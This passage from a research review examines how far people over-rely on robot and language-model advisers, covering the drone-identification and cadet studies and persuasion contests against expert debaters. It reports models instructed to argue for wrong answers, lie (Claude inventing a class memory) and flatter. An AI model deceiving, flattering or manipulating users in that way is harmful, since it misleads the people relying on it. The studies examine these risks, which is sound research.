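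Holbrook and colleagues say that people might have inferred the robot was faulty because it disagreed so often, but frequent disagreement was weak evidence of a fault. Someone who is right 72% of the time will disagree with an independent robot that is right 90% of the time in about 32% of trials, or roughly four in 12. Six or more disagreements would still happen by chance about one time in six. A person who believed she was barely better than chance would expect five or six disagreements even with that robot. Feedback after each answer would have given her much better evidence of the robot's accuracy.

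If the robot had been right 80% of the time, and the students had reversed their right and wrong answers at the same rates as before, their accuracy would have risen from 72% to about 80% instead of falling to 63%. Whether these reversals helped therefore depended on how accurate the robot was, and the students had no way to tell. A robot's claim that it is "fallible" does not help much, because it is true of both a good robot and a random one.

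No group in the experiments got a second try without advice, and none had a human adviser, which limits what the experiments can show about robots in particular. A human stranger who said "I don't agree" half of the time might have changed just as many minds.

### From the laboratory to real operations

Holbrook and colleagues say that the task does not model how armed forces identify targets. They tested the images beforehand so that people would be neither very certain nor completely lost, the conditions in which advice can have the most influence. A real analyst can usually look at an image for longer than 650 milliseconds, go back to it or ask for another source. The participants were students and members of the public, and the researchers call for studies with soldiers, police officers and emergency medical staff. They also say that the task was not especially stressful, so it did not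 test the effects of fear or fatigue.

One remedy they propose is to make people deliberate before they see the machine's recommendation. Their results suggest that deliberation would need to involve more than committing to an answer, because every participant had already chosen and rated their confidence before the robot spoke, and participants still reversed their choices most of the time.

Two later studies tested people in military training, though neither repeats the experiment. In *Robots in the moral loop* (2025), Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues had 62 US military cadets work for three months with either a humanoid robot or a human adviser in command exercises. The cadets then faced a dilemma about how many soldiers to sacrifice to save civilians. When their adviser recommended in writing that they minimise total deaths, 20 of the 41 cadets with a robot and 10 of the 21 with a human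 changed their answers. When the adviser then recommended the opposite, 28 of those 30 changed again. The dilemma has no right answer, so these changes are not evidence of over-reliance, but they suggest that after months of working together, a robot's advice can sway trained people about as much as a human's.

*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) used a task closer to the drone task, though without a robot. In the study, 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point used the shape of the wings and tail to decide whether aircraft were friendly or hostile. The cadets answered, received advice from an AI system or a human analyst, and could then change their answer. The researchers compared them with 702 members of the public of similar age and education, from nine countries, who had done the same task in 2022.

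Cadets followed wrong advice in 3.9% of the easier trials with AI advice, and the public did so in 9.0%. Those figures include the trials in which the AI was right, which were about half. When the researchers counted only trials with wrong advice and adjusted for differences such as age and practice scores, the figures were 8.3% and 18.2%. Cadets switched nearly twice as often when they heard that the adviser had been extensively tested as when they heard that testing was still under way, while the public switched at nearly the same rate in both cases. Whether the adviser was an AI or a human made no significant difference to either group.

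These rates can't be compared directly with the much higher ones in the drone task, because the denominators differ. Only people who start with a right answer can abandon it. In practice trials, the cadets were right 77% of the time and the public 52%. If they did about as well in the easier trials, the cadets gave up roughly one in ten of their right answers when the AI contradicted them, and the public about one in three. The students in the drone task gave up about half of theirs.

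Kahn and colleagues also report that cadets rejected right advice in 44.4% of trials and the public in 45.1%, far more often than either group followed wrong advice. Those figures are hard to accept. Cadets would have had to reject nearly nine in ten pieces of right advice, which is possible only if their first answers were nearly always wrong. The count probably includes trials in which the AI agreed with the cadet and there was nothing to change.

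The cadets' lower rate of following wrong advice does not have that problem, and it is the best evidence so far that the drone result may overstate how much trained people would rely on the advice. Kahn and colleagues think military education is the likely reason, but say they cannot prove it. The cadets volunteered, and they answered three years after the public did, when AI tools were much more familiar. Both groups had also practised with feedback, and in the easier trials they could check the advice against the picture in front of them. The students in the drone task had only their memory of a symbol shown for less than a second.

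## Language-model advisers that were wrong every time

The drone task gave people no feedback on which of their answers were right. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) gave some participants this feedback and withheld it from others. Most of the advisers were language models that chatted by text, and none were robots. For some participants, the model argued for the wrong answer in each of the first four conversations. The researchers then measured whether people still followed it in a fifth. They ran four experiments and publicly registered their hypotheses and analysis plans before analysing any data.

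### Five conversations with an adviser

Participants first answered 30 two-choice questions and rated their confidence in each answer from 0 to 100. The researchers picked questions that people find hard, covering physics, probability, logic and general facts. One was about which way a helium balloon moves in a car that accelerates forward (the answer is forward). Students got about half of the questions right, as they would by guessing.

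Participants then discussed five of the questions with an adviser, for up to five minutes each. In the first three experiments, the adviser was OpenAI's GPT-4.5. It had hidden instructions to argue for a given answer and build rapport, and it was allowed to lie. Apart from a warning in the consent form that the study involved some deception, participants knew only that they would talk to "an advisor" who might not always be correct. In the first experiment, the average conversation lasted 1.2 minutes and had six messages.

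The first four conversations gave the adviser a track record. They covered two right and two wrong answers that the participant had been very confident about. An adviser that was always right supported the two right answers and disputed the two wrong ones, and an adviser that was always wrong did the reverse. A third kind of adviser was right half the time.

In the fifth conversation, the adviser always disagreed with the participant, so the share of participants who adopted its answer is the share who switched from their own. In every experiment except the third, the adviser's fifth answer was right for about half of the participants, regardless of its earlier record. This let the researchers separate the effect of that record from the effect of the fifth answer being right.

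### Questions that participants were unsure about

The 123 psychology undergraduates in Experiment 1 learned the right answer after each conversation. They had been very unsure about the fifth question, with an average confidence of 21 out of 100. On that question, 95% of participants switched to the adviser's answer when the adviser had been right every time, 80% when it had been right half the time, and 61% when it had been wrong every time.

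Jones and colleagues calculated a chance baseline to allow for people who would have switched without advice. If c is a participant's confidence from 0 to 1, the assumed chance of switching is (1 − c)/2, so someone who is certain never switches and someone who is purely guessing switches half the time. The baseline averaged about 40%, and participants with the adviser that was always wrong switched roughly 21 percentage points more often than that. The 40% is an estimate from the formula, because no group answered twice without advice.

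When participants disagreed with the adviser that had been right every time, and its answer was now false, they followed it in 96% of cases. They had good reason to, because they were close to guessing and the adviser had just been right four times in a row.

The 61% is harder to justify. Participants might have arrived with a high opinion of such advisers, but to reasonably keep following this one, they would have had to give that opinion more weight than the only four answers they had been able to check. For example, a participant who began as if she had already seen the adviser get nine out of ten questions right would, after four errors, put its record at nine out of 14, or 64%. She could then still reasonably follow it on a question where she was guessing.

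After the fifth conversation, the students' average confidence rose from 21 to 76, while their accuracy was 47%, compared with 51% before.

Experiment 2 repeated the procedure with 128 undergraduates but gave them no feedback. In the fifth disagreement, participants sided with the adviser 90% of the time when it had always been right, 88% when it had been right half the time, and 89% when it had always been wrong. The researchers had expected people to pick up some hints of a bad adviser over four conversations, but found no sign of this on this measure.

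The design made those hints scarce. Every adviser agreed with two of a participant's four confident answers and disputed the other two, so a participant without the answer key saw the same pattern of agreement from a perfect adviser as from a useless one. Jones and colleagues cite two earlier studies in which people did judge advisers without feedback. In one, by Yaniv and Kleinberger, participants estimated the dates of historical events, and an adviser who dated the US constitution to 1450 would have looked ignorant to almost anyone. Advisers could not make such an obvious error on questions with two plausible answers.

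Participants' confidence was also an unusually poor guide to whether they were right, since 45% of the answers they gave with at least 90% confidence were wrong. People who know a field well would notice sooner that an adviser was unreliable, because it would keep contradicting them on things they are sure of. The result therefore applies best to people who know little about the subject, such as a search volunteer listening to an estimate of how long someone can survive in wet clothes.

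Participants resisted some of the false arguments. In the first four conversations of Experiment 2, when they disagreed with the adviser, they ended up accepting its answer 83% of the time if it was always right and 53% if it was always wrong. Yet people who had rejected false arguments followed the adviser in the fifth conversation as often as everyone else. They may have been sure enough to keep their own answers but not to conclude that the adviser was bad.

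### Questions that participants had answered correctly and confidently

The first two experiments took place at different times, so something other than feedback might explain the difference between them. In Experiment 3, the researchers randomly assigned 420 students to get feedback or not. They also made the adviser's task harder by using, as the fifth question, the one each participant had answered correctly with the most confidence (95 on average). The adviser always argued for the wrong answer, so anyone who switched gave up a right answer. The chance baseline was only about 3%.

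Half of the students had no conversation and saw only a single line telling them which answer was supposedly correct, with no reasons. This hint is closer to the evacuation robot's pointing arms, or to the short prepared remarks of the robot in the drone task.

The table gives the share of people in all four experiments who adopted the adviser's answer to the fifth question. The columns show the adviser's record before that question.

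| | Always right | Right half the time | Always wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Unsure of their answer** | | | |
| Experiment 1, conversation with feedback | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| Experiment 2, conversation without feedback | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| **Confident and correct** | | | |
| Experiment 3, conversation with feedback | 67% | not tested | 21% |
| Experiment 3, conversation without feedback | 38% | not tested | 48% |
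| Experiment 3, hint with feedback | 25% | not tested | 6% |
| Experiment 3, hint without feedback | 19% | not tested | 16% |
| **Confident, right or wrong** | | | |
| Experiment 4, language model with feedback | 90% | 55% | not tested |
| Experiment 4, human adviser with feedback | 51% | 45% | not tested |

Again, the adviser's record mattered only when people received feedback. With feedback, the adviser that had always been wrong persuaded 21% of people, which was not reliably above chance. Without feedback, it persuaded 48% to abandon a correct answer they had been almost certain of. The adviser that had always been right persuaded 38%, and the difference between the two could easily be due to chance.

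Overall, conversation persuaded 42% of people and the hint persuaded 17%. Speech had made little difference in the drone experiments, but the robot there gave no reasons, whereas this adviser argued and answered questions. The comparison between conversation and hint is flawed, because the instructions described the hint as coming from "an experimental AI assistant", while people in the conversations expected "an advisor". The word "experimental" may have put some people off.

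A good record helped the hint and the conversation about equally. Jones and colleagues had predicted that a conversation would give people more to go on when judging an adviser and so make the record matter more, but the planned test did not support this. People seem to learn whether a source is right or wrong much as they would with a gauge, and the conversation separately adds persuasive force.

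Conversation was more persuasive than hints, and it also helped people tell right advice from wrong, even though the model argued as hard as it could for both. In the first four rounds without feedback, participants who disagreed with the adviser accepted 81% of its true answers and 48% of its false ones after a conversation, compared with 25% and 32% after a hint. If true and false advice were equally common in these disagreements, people would end up right about 67% of the time after a conversation and 47% after a hint.

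This advantage for the truth grew with people's initial confidence. Across all four experiments, it was about 1 percentage point for people who were 50% confident and 17 points for those who were 90% confident. People with no view of their own had little to test the argument against. The model also sometimes conceded when it had to defend a falsehood. It conceded in 54% of conversations where it had to claim that a sourdough starter that doubles daily and fills its jar on day ten half fills it on day five. Excluding every conversation in which the model conceded reduced the overall advantage for true answers to borderline statistical significance, but the link with confidence remained.

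### Other people as advisers

For Experiment 4, the researchers recruited adults in the United States through a paid online panel and used GPT-5 as the language model. Some of the 263 people who made the decisions talked to the model, and the rest to another participant. Both kinds of adviser had the same instructions to argue for an assigned answer, and nobody learned which kind they had. Everyone received feedback, and the adviser had been right either every time or half the time. The questions were ones people had answered confidently, rightly or wrongly.

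Participants ended up agreeing with the language model in 83% of conversations and with the human in 65%. Those figures include conversations in which the adviser supported the participant's initial view. In the fifth conversation, the adviser never did, and the rates work out to about 71% and 48%. The allocation was not fully random, because people who waited three minutes without finding a human partner were assigned to the language model instead. The result held when the researchers excluded them.

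The humans were weak opponents. They had scored about as well as guessing on the same questions, they had to argue against their own first answer nearly half the time, and their typical message was a quarter as long as the model's. Even when their assigned answer was true, they made false statements in 35% of conversations, compared with about 5% for the model. One such statement was that Mount Everest is less than a mile tall. Contests with paid and expert persuaders provide a tougher comparison.

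People were more selective with the human advisers. In the fifth conversation, they accepted 65% of the humans' true answers and 33% of the false ones, compared with 78% and 63% for the model. That would leave them right about 66% of the time after talking to a person and 58% after talking to the model. However, the experiment was too small to establish that the gap in acceptance between true and false answers differed between human advisers and the model. A more persuasive adviser can leave people less accurate if its extra persuasiveness applies equally to true and false advice.

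### Where reliance starts, and what lowers it

In Experiment 4, people deferred to the language model before it had proved itself, adopting its answer in 83% of the disagreements in their first conversation. After four correct answers the figure was 90%, but the rise was not reliable in the planned test. A record of errors lowered the figure to 55%. In the experiments without feedback, reliance mostly stayed where it had begun.

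Jones and colleagues conclude that trust in these systems starts high and falls when people see errors. The claim that errors reduce trust is well supported. It is less certain that a good record does nothing to increase trust, because the first conversations contained more true answers than the fifth, and true answers made the adviser more persuasive. The researchers afterwards made a fairer comparison, which showed a rise from 74% to 90%.

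Earlier research on algorithms seemed to give conflicting results. *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) reports five studies in which people forecast real outcomes, such as how well business students had done on their course. Participants could tie a bonus payment to a statistical model's forecasts or to a human's, which were their own in four of the studies and another person's in the fifth. Participants who had first seen the model's forecasts and the size of its errors were less likely to choose it, even though it made smaller errors than the humans in every study. Of the people who saw both the model and the human forecast, 83% saw the model do better, and even they were less likely to choose it than people who had never seen it forecast.

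In *Algorithm appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019), the label on the advice had the opposite effect. The researchers asked 202 people to guess someone's weight from a photograph, then showed them all the same estimate, 163 pounds. Half were told that it came from an algorithm and half that it came from other people. The researchers measured weight on advice, the fraction of the distance from the first guess to the advice that a person moves. Someone who starts at 143 pounds and moves to 152 has covered nine of the 20 pounds, so their weight on advice is 0.45. The average was 0.45 for the algorithm and 0.30 for other people.

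Logg and colleagues point out that the two findings are more compatible than their names suggest. In the studies by Dietvorst and colleagues, people who had seen no forecasts chose the model more often than the human, and the aversion came from seeing the model make mistakes. Likewise, people in the language-model experiments deferred at first and became more cautious once they had seen mistakes.

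Watching the statistical model perform lowered confidence in it in all four studies that tested this, but watching a human perform lowered confidence in the human in only one. Similarly, in Experiment 4, a record of errors reduced how often people followed the language model from 90% to 55%, but made no reliable difference for human advisers (51% with a perfect record and 45% with errors). Even so, people followed the flawed model about as often as they followed a human with a perfect record.

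Participants in *Algorithm Aversion*, however, under-relied on their adviser, giving it up even though it was better than they were. In the language-model experiments, many people kept following an adviser that had been wrong every time. One reason may be that a statistical model gives only a number, while a language model generates a new argument for each answer. Experiment 3 fits this explanation, because feedback cut reliance on the always-wrong hint to 6%, while reliance stayed at 21% with conversation. The tasks also differed in that the forecasters had to commit to the model or a human in advance, often for ten forecasts at once, while the students could judge each answer as it came.

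Neither older study shows that people rely on algorithms too much. The advice in the weight-guessing task was one pound off, and people who thought it came from an algorithm still moved their guesses less than halfway towards it. Logg and colleagues also report that national security professionals relied less on algorithmic advice than lay people did, and were less accurate as a result.

### Mistakes, deception and flattery

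After Experiment 1, participants rated on a seven-point scale how likely it was that the adviser had made honest errors and how likely it was that someone had instructed it to argue for wrong answers. For the adviser that was always wrong, the averages were 5.7 and 5.9 respectively. Participants had noticed that something was wrong but did not favour either explanation, although only the second was true. The question and the consent form may each have suggested the idea of deception to them.

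How a person should respond depends on whether the adviser is wrong by mistake or has been instructed to mislead. An adviser that has made four mistakes may well be right on the fifth question, particularly if the subject has changed. One instructed to mislead will not improve, and on a question with two answers a person could do better by choosing the one it doesn't recommend. Jones and colleagues worry that people would treat a system working against them as merely unreliable.

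To find out which tactics were associated with success, the researchers had another language model, GPT-5.5, label the 3,563 conversations for 14 features, such as mathematical argument, appeals to authority and compliments. Flattery had the most robust link to winning a disagreement. Counting only the adviser's opening message and adjusting for how the participant had begun, flattery was associated with about 2.5 times the odds of success, equivalent to a 71% chance of switching instead of 50%. Appeals to authority were associated with failure in the simplest analysis.

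Flattery was not randomly assigned, so it may partly reflect conversations that were already going well. Two human raters agreed only moderately on what counted as flattery. GPT-5 flattered in 8% of conversations, compared with 40% for GPT-4.5 on the same questions, but still won 90% of the final disagreements after a good record, so flattery cannot be essential. Experiments with warm and talkative robots test friendliness more directly because they vary it deliberately.

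People who said they enjoyed effortful thinking were somewhat harder to persuade. Those who rated themselves more expert in physics, logic or probability had scored better on the questions but were no harder to persuade.

### How far this carries to a robot

The most worrying result is that people without feedback follow a useless adviser as readily as a good one. It comes entirely from psychology students at one American university. The adults in Experiment 4 always received feedback, so that experiment did not test this. Participants earned nothing for being right, and the researchers suggest that people with something at stake might take more care. All five conversations also took place in one sitting, whereas people use a chatbot or work with a robot for months.

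The adviser also differed from an ordinary assistant, which usually argues for the answer it would have chosen anyway and may concede when a user objects. We cannot tell from the experiments whether a model that errs by accident would sound less sure, or would sound just as sure but have no hidden instruction for anyone to discover.

This evidence applies only indirectly to robots. Participants typed and read, and could look back over what the adviser had written. A search volunteer with a headset hears each sentence once, while walking, but she can also look at the ground in front of her, whereas a student puzzling over a balloon had no such evidence to check. The role of feedback is the finding most likely to carry over, since Experiment 3 found it for a bare hint as well as for a conversation. Jones and colleagues compared immediate, authoritative feedback only with no feedback, so their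 results don't show how much the late or doubtful answers that a search volunteer gets would help.

### What users say and what they do

People who use language models every day give a more reassuring account. In *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations*, Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe (2025) asked 192 people online mostly open-ended questions about hallucinations, the false but plausible statements that these models produce. Nearly all the respondents were in Germany, Switzerland or Austria, and 187 used language models. About two-thirds had noticed hallucinations. When asked how this had affected their trust, 49% reported no change, 20% a slight loss and 31% a significant loss.

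Many respondents described adjusting their trust to the task. One wrote, "If it's ok to be wrong, then I trust the information 100%", but put their trust at 70–80% when the answer had to be correct. About 38% said they always checked the model's answers, and another 51% said they sometimes did, depending on the situation. The researchers conclude that hallucinations lead people to calibrate their trust to the context rather than lose it in every context.

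Unlike the participants in the experiments, the survey's respondents chose their own tasks, cared about some of the answers, and could look things up or try the advice and see what happened. If they do check the advice when it matters, they create the feedback that some of the students lacked, and the two studies don't contradict each other.

The survey did not measure how accurate the models were or whether anyone's checking caught an error, so it cannot show that trust matched reliability. Ryser and colleagues found that some respondents claimed to verify everything and then admitted accepting summaries uncritically. Others seem to have lost trust only when the questionnaire showed them an example of a hallucination. The paper also cites a global study by KPMG and the University of Melbourne in which 66% of employees relied on a model's output without checking its accuracy. That seems at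 odds with the 89% in Ryser's survey who said they checked at least sometimes.

The experiments give a more specific reason for caution about self-reports, because students' opinions of the advisers were better calibrated than their decisions to follow them. Students in Experiment 1 rated the always-wrong adviser's reliability at 2.5 out of 7, yet 61% took its advice. In Experiment 2, where nobody received feedback, students correctly judged that the always-right adviser had made fewer errors than the always-wrong one (3.0 against 4.0 on the same kind of scale), but they followed both equally. A survey alone would have shown some awareness of the problem, but not whether students acted on it.

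In *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) gave 77 participants three tasks to do with a model based on GPT-4: ranking items by their usefulness for survival, summarising a scientific article, and planning a trip to Copenhagen. The researchers planted errors in the model's answers, such as false admission prices, and used software to log every click, scroll, pause and paste. They measured over-reliance by how many errors remained in the finished summary and trip plan, and by how much the model worsened the survival rankings.

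Unlike the students discussing balloons, these participants could check the model's answers, because they had the article and a search engine beside the chat window, though only 15 minutes for each task. In the trip-planning task, heavy over-reliers typically copied and pasted five or six times a minute, often whole paragraphs, and edited little. Those who relied less pasted one to three times and sometimes revised the text. In the other tasks, people who relied less read the instructions first, or studied the model's answer once and then finished the ranking on their own, while over-reliers went back to it for each item.

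These patterns are correlations in small groups. Liu and colleagues used software to find 154 clusters of similar behaviour, and only 18 stood out for high or low over-reliance. The researchers inferred people's thinking mainly from mouse movements, and partly from what participants wrote afterwards. One pattern came from just nine people in the survival task, who paused for a long time, typed and deleted text, and sometimes asked the model follow-up questions before adopting its answer. In a survey, those nine could truthfully have said that they question what a language model tells them.

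## Language models against paid and expert human persuaders

In Jones and colleagues' last experiment, GPT-5 won more disagreements than human advisers who knew little about the questions and often had to argue against their own view. Other researchers have given the humans a better chance by offering cash prizes, allowing weeks of preparation and, in one case, recruiting world debating champions. These contests took place in text chats, without robots. They show how persuasive language models can be, but inferring over-reliance from that takes several more steps.

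### A quiz with money at stake

Schoenegger, Salvi and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Human Persuaders*, recruited 1,242 people in the United States for an online quiz. Some answered ten two-choice questions alone. Others discussed each question for up to three minutes with a persuader, who was either another participant or Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a language model made by Anthropic. For each question, the persuader was randomly assigned to argue for the right or the wrong answer. Quiz takers knew the persuader might be a person or an AI and might not be helpful.

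Everyone earned £5. The 50 most persuasive humans, about one in seven, won another £10, and so did 75 of the most accurate quiz takers. Under its instructions, Claude was in a role-play where it could lie but must never reveal which side it was on. When it had to deny that Darwin sailed on the *Beagle*, it named the *Endeavour* and claimed to remember this from a history of science class, while a human with the same task named the *Terrier*.

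| | Claude | Human persuader |
|---|---|---|
| Final answer matched the persuader's, all questions | 67.5% | 59.9% |
| Matched when the persuader argued for the right answer | 88.6% | 85.1% |
| Matched when the persuader argued for the wrong answer | 45.7% | 35.4% |
| Accuracy after arguments for the right answer | 82.4% | 78.0% |
| Accuracy after arguments for the wrong answer | 55.1% | 62.4% |

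People who took the quiz alone got 70.2% right. (The accuracy figures do not exactly mirror the matching rates because a third of the question pool asked for forecasts. On those, the "right" side was a recent trend, which failed to hold for four of the 18 questions.)

The first three rows show what Schoenegger and colleagues call compliance. A persuader everyone ignored would still score about 50% overall, because persuaders were randomly assigned a side to argue. Claude scored about 17.5 points above that baseline, and the humans scored about 10 points above it.

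Quiz takers could partly tell good arguments from bad ones. On the questions that weren't forecasts, people working alone got about 80% right, rising to 94% after Claude's true arguments and falling to 60% after its false ones. So its true arguments corrected about 70% of the answers that would have been wrong, while its false arguments spoiled about 25% of those that would have been right.

The paper also says that persuasion raised and lowered quiz takers' earnings, but it infers this from their accuracy and gives no amounts. The number of bonuses was fixed, so persuasion could change who won one but not the quiz takers' total earnings.

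Claude also made people more confident without making them more accurate overall. Their confidence averaged 79 out of 100, compared with 67 for people working alone. Averaged across questions with true arguments and questions with false ones, their accuracy was about 69%, slightly lower than that of people working alone.

Claude's lead over the humans began at about 13 points and shrank by about a point with each question. A later analysis found that only its false arguments became less persuasive, and that people who had resisted a false argument became harder to persuade. Nobody told the participants the right answers during the quiz, but they knew enough of them to catch some of the errors, unlike the students in Jones and colleagues' experiment without feedback.

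The revised paper adds a second study, in which 374 people took a similar quiz with another model, DeepSeek v3, and 185 took it alone. Questions about personal finance and conspiracy theories replaced the forecasts. DeepSeek's true arguments raised accuracy by 8.3 points and its false ones lowered it by 17.5. DeepSeek was better than the first study's human persuaders at misleading people, but no better at steering them to the truth. This comparison is weaker than the first study's because no new human persuaders took part and some questions were different. Accuracy also had more room to fall from about 70% than to rise.

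### Debating champions and professional fundraisers

A one-in-seven chance of £10 is a modest incentive, and the human persuaders wrote only about 14 words on each question, compared with Claude's 70. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) tested language models against much stronger human persuaders in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, a preprint from June 2026 that they have since revised. In four experiments, people or recent language models tried to persuade 6,923 participants, who did not know which they were talking to.

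In the first three experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text for a median of 14 minutes, and rated it again. A comparison group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic. The table shows how much further each kind of persuader moved opinion than the non-political chat did. In every human group except the random online workers, the best four persuaders also won between £250 and £1,000.

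| Persuaders | Pay and preparation | Change in opinion (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Random online workers | £12 an hour, no preparation | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | £140 an hour, a week's notice of the issues | 6.9 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | £24 an hour, 3 hours of practice | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | £30 an hour, about 8 hours of paid research | 8.3 |
| The same debaters after coaching | £30 an hour, about 8 more hours with a coaching tool | 9.7 |
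| Language models | instructions to argue with facts and evidence | about 13 |

The 56 debaters, four of them world champions, had voted on which issues to argue. For the coaching, 43 of them practised against the AI, studied how much each of their earlier conversations had changed the other person's opinion, and saw what the AI would have written in their place. They then made about 54% more factual claims per conversation, but their gain in persuasiveness was small enough to be due to chance. None of the 275 people who competed in the first two experiments did reliably better than the AI did on average.

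The fourth experiment measured real donations. Participants talked to Claude Opus 4.6 or to one of 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised funds for Save the Children for seven years, and then decided how much of a £1 bonus to give to the charity. Compared with people who had chatted about something else, those who talked to a canvasser gave about 7p more on average, and those who talked to Claude gave about 21p more. The paper's claim that AI was more than three times as effective compares these increases, not the total donations. The canvassers had to type, though they presumably usually raise money by speaking to people.

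### Why the models persuade, and what happens to accuracy

The debaters took about 95 seconds to write a 54-word reply, while the models wrote 294 words in under a second. When Hackenburg and colleagues held the models to roughly the debaters' speed and length, the models' advantage over the coached debaters disappeared. Under these limits, the number of checkable factual claims in a conversation fell from about 37 to 12, and participants said they had learned less and heard weaker arguments. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasiveness. This is a correlation, and the limits on speed and length affected other things besides the number of claims, but both results suggest that making more factual claims helps to persuade people.

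Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) came to a similar conclusion in an earlier and much larger study, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*. They had language models discuss 707 political issues with 76,977 people in the UK. Models told to provide facts and evidence were 27% more persuasive than models told simply to be as persuasive as possible. Storytelling and appeals to a person's moral values worked less well.

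Training for persuasion also made models more persuasive. The researchers trained a second model to predict how much each possible reply would change a person's mind, and used it to choose the best of at least 12 replies at every turn. This raised the effect of a small, freely available model from about 6 points to 9, which matched a version of GPT-4o. Personalising the replies by giving the model information such as a participant's age, politics and initial opinion added less than half a point on average.

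The two research groups disagree about style. Schoenegger and colleagues found that emphatic words such as "absolutely" and "completely" statistically explained part of Claude's advantage over humans. But DeepSeek used such words more often than Claude and persuaded people less. In the contests with debaters and canvassers, the AI used fewer emphatic words than the humans did and was still more persuasive. The evidence therefore supports the volume of information as an explanation more than a confident tone, at least for long written conversations about politics.

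The methods that made the models more persuasive in the 2025 project usually made them less accurate. Hackenburg and colleagues rated more than 466,000 claims with software that they had checked against professional fact-checkers. When a version of GPT-4o was told to argue with information, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. The training method reduced accuracy by about 2 points in the open models. In the most persuasive combinations of model, instructions and training, a conversation contained about 22 claims, 30% of them inaccurate. The average conversation contained fewer than six, 16% of them inaccurate. A person would therefore have read six or seven inaccurate claims instead of about one.

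The false claims do not seem to have caused the extra persuasion. When the researchers told one model to make up information, it became less accurate but no more persuasive. Perhaps a model that has to supply many facts runs out of ones it can state accurately. The loss of accuracy is not inevitable, since some of the models in the 2026 contests made accurate claims more often than the human persuaders did.

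Participants in the 2026 contests were poor at telling which persuaders were less accurate. The share of a persuader's claims that were false had almost no correlation (0.05) with the participant's sense that the persuader had lied or made things up.

### From persuasion to over-reliance

These findings might seem to show that people will over-rely on a robot with a language model. That argument needs four premises:

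1. Language models are very persuasive in conversation.
2. A robot that gives advice through a language model will be persuasive too.
3. The extra persuasion will lead people to follow the robot more often than its accuracy warrants, and not just to accept more of its good advice.
4. People who change their minds in a conversation will also act on the robot's advice throughout a shared task.

Strong evidence shows that language models can persuade people, at least in text conversations between strangers about political opinions or quiz answers. The other premises need more scrutiny.

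Whether persuasion leads to over-reliance depends on the adviser's accuracy. Take the searcher and the drone again, with two places to look and independent errors. She is right with probability h and the drone with probability r. When they disagree, she accepts a share a of its right recommendations and a share b of its wrong ones. Her final accuracy is

h + a·r(1 − h) − b·h(1 − r).

If a more persuasive voice raises the share of right advice she accepts (a) and the share of wrong advice she accepts (b) by the same amount d, her accuracy changes by d(r − h), where r is the drone's accuracy and h is her accuracy without it. Persuasion therefore helps her if the drone is more accurate than she is, and harms her if it is less accurate. If she is right 70% of the time on her own, a rise of 20 percentage points in both shares raises her accuracy by 2 points when the drone is right 80% of the time,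 and lowers it by 2 points when the drone is right 60% of the time. She accepts more wrong advice in both cases, so over-reliance by that measure grows even when persuasion makes her more accurate.

The quiz gives a rough threshold for a real model. Claude's arguments raised accuracy by 12.2 points when they were true and lowered it by 15.1 when they were false. If those effects stayed the same whatever the mix of true and false arguments, people would do better with Claude than alone once it was right in more than about 55% of cases, and better than with a human persuader once it was right in more than about 62%. A drone right 80% of the time would pass both thresholds, while one right 60% of the time would pass only the first. These thresholds depend on how much people already know, so they would not apply directly to a search.

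The danger is greatest when an adviser's accuracy falls and its persuasiveness does not, as with the drone in fog. The 2025 project raises the possibility that developers could cause this by training a model to persuade. But it measured the accuracy of individual claims rather than recommendations, and a model can support a good recommendation with a false fact. Of these studies, only the quiz shows whether people ended up with better or worse judgements, because the 2025 project and the contests with debaters used political proposals, which can't be marked right or wrong.

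Changing people's opinions also may not lead them to act. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, had language models encourage people to sign real petitions. In their second experiment, a conversation raised the share who signed by 19.7 percentage points. But the versions that changed opinions most did not gain the most signatures. Instructing the models to provide information about the issue was among the most effective strategies for changing opinions, but the least effective of eight for getting people to sign.

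Across the 15 versions in the first experiment, the correlation between the two effects was 0.05. With so few versions, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.5 to 0.5, so a moderate correlation is still possible. Hackenburg and colleagues also found that the models changed opinions mostly among people who did not already support the petition, although most of the signatures they gained came from people who did. By analogy, a good argument might convince the searcher that the gully is the better choice without getting her to climb down, while a simple prompt could be enough to get her to go if she already half believed it.

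Changing an opinion or donation once also differs from relying on an adviser throughout a task. In the opinion experiments, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 five to ten months later. After about four and a half months, the earlier conversations had no detectable effect on a new donation. This fading matters less when a person acts on a robot's advice within minutes. But a shared task involves many decisions, and people may see the results of some of them. Claude's lead shrank over ten questions, which suggests that a persuasive adviser can lose influence within half an hour if people catch it arguing for wrong answers.

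### What is missing for robots

The premise that a robot would be just as persuasive has the least evidence. At an ordinary speaking pace of about 150 words a minute, one of the models' 294-word replies would take two minutes to speak, and few people searching a hillside would listen to it. A human adviser can also speak as fast as a robot, so the model would lose much of the speed advantage it had over people who were typing. Short replies are still not harmless, because the models that kept to about 55 words moved opinions by about 10 points, as much as the coached debaters did.

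Hackenburg and colleagues say that people may be more or less persuasive in speech or face to face, where rapport and standing could matter more. They also cite research that found political messages only slightly more persuasive in video than in text. Experiments with robots that make small talk and respond warmly address this question more directly.

The models also had instructions to persuade, and to lie when necessary in the quiz, while a robot adviser usually has instructions to help. It might still persuade people without instructions to do so, because helpful assistants give detailed, factual explanations, which worked best at changing political opinions. Researchers could test how much the instructions matter by having one robot make the same recommendations under both sets of instructions and recording how often people accept the right and wrong ones.

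## Robots that converse: small talk, responsiveness and warmth

The persuasion contests tested short text chats between strangers. A workplace robot shares a space and a job with someone, and a language model lets it make friendly small talk while they work. This could change how much people like the robot, how much they say they trust it, or how often they act on its advice, but only the last of these is reliance. To isolate the effect of friendliness on reliance, researchers have to vary the robot's manner while keeping the accuracy of its advice fixed.

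### A robot arm that made small talk

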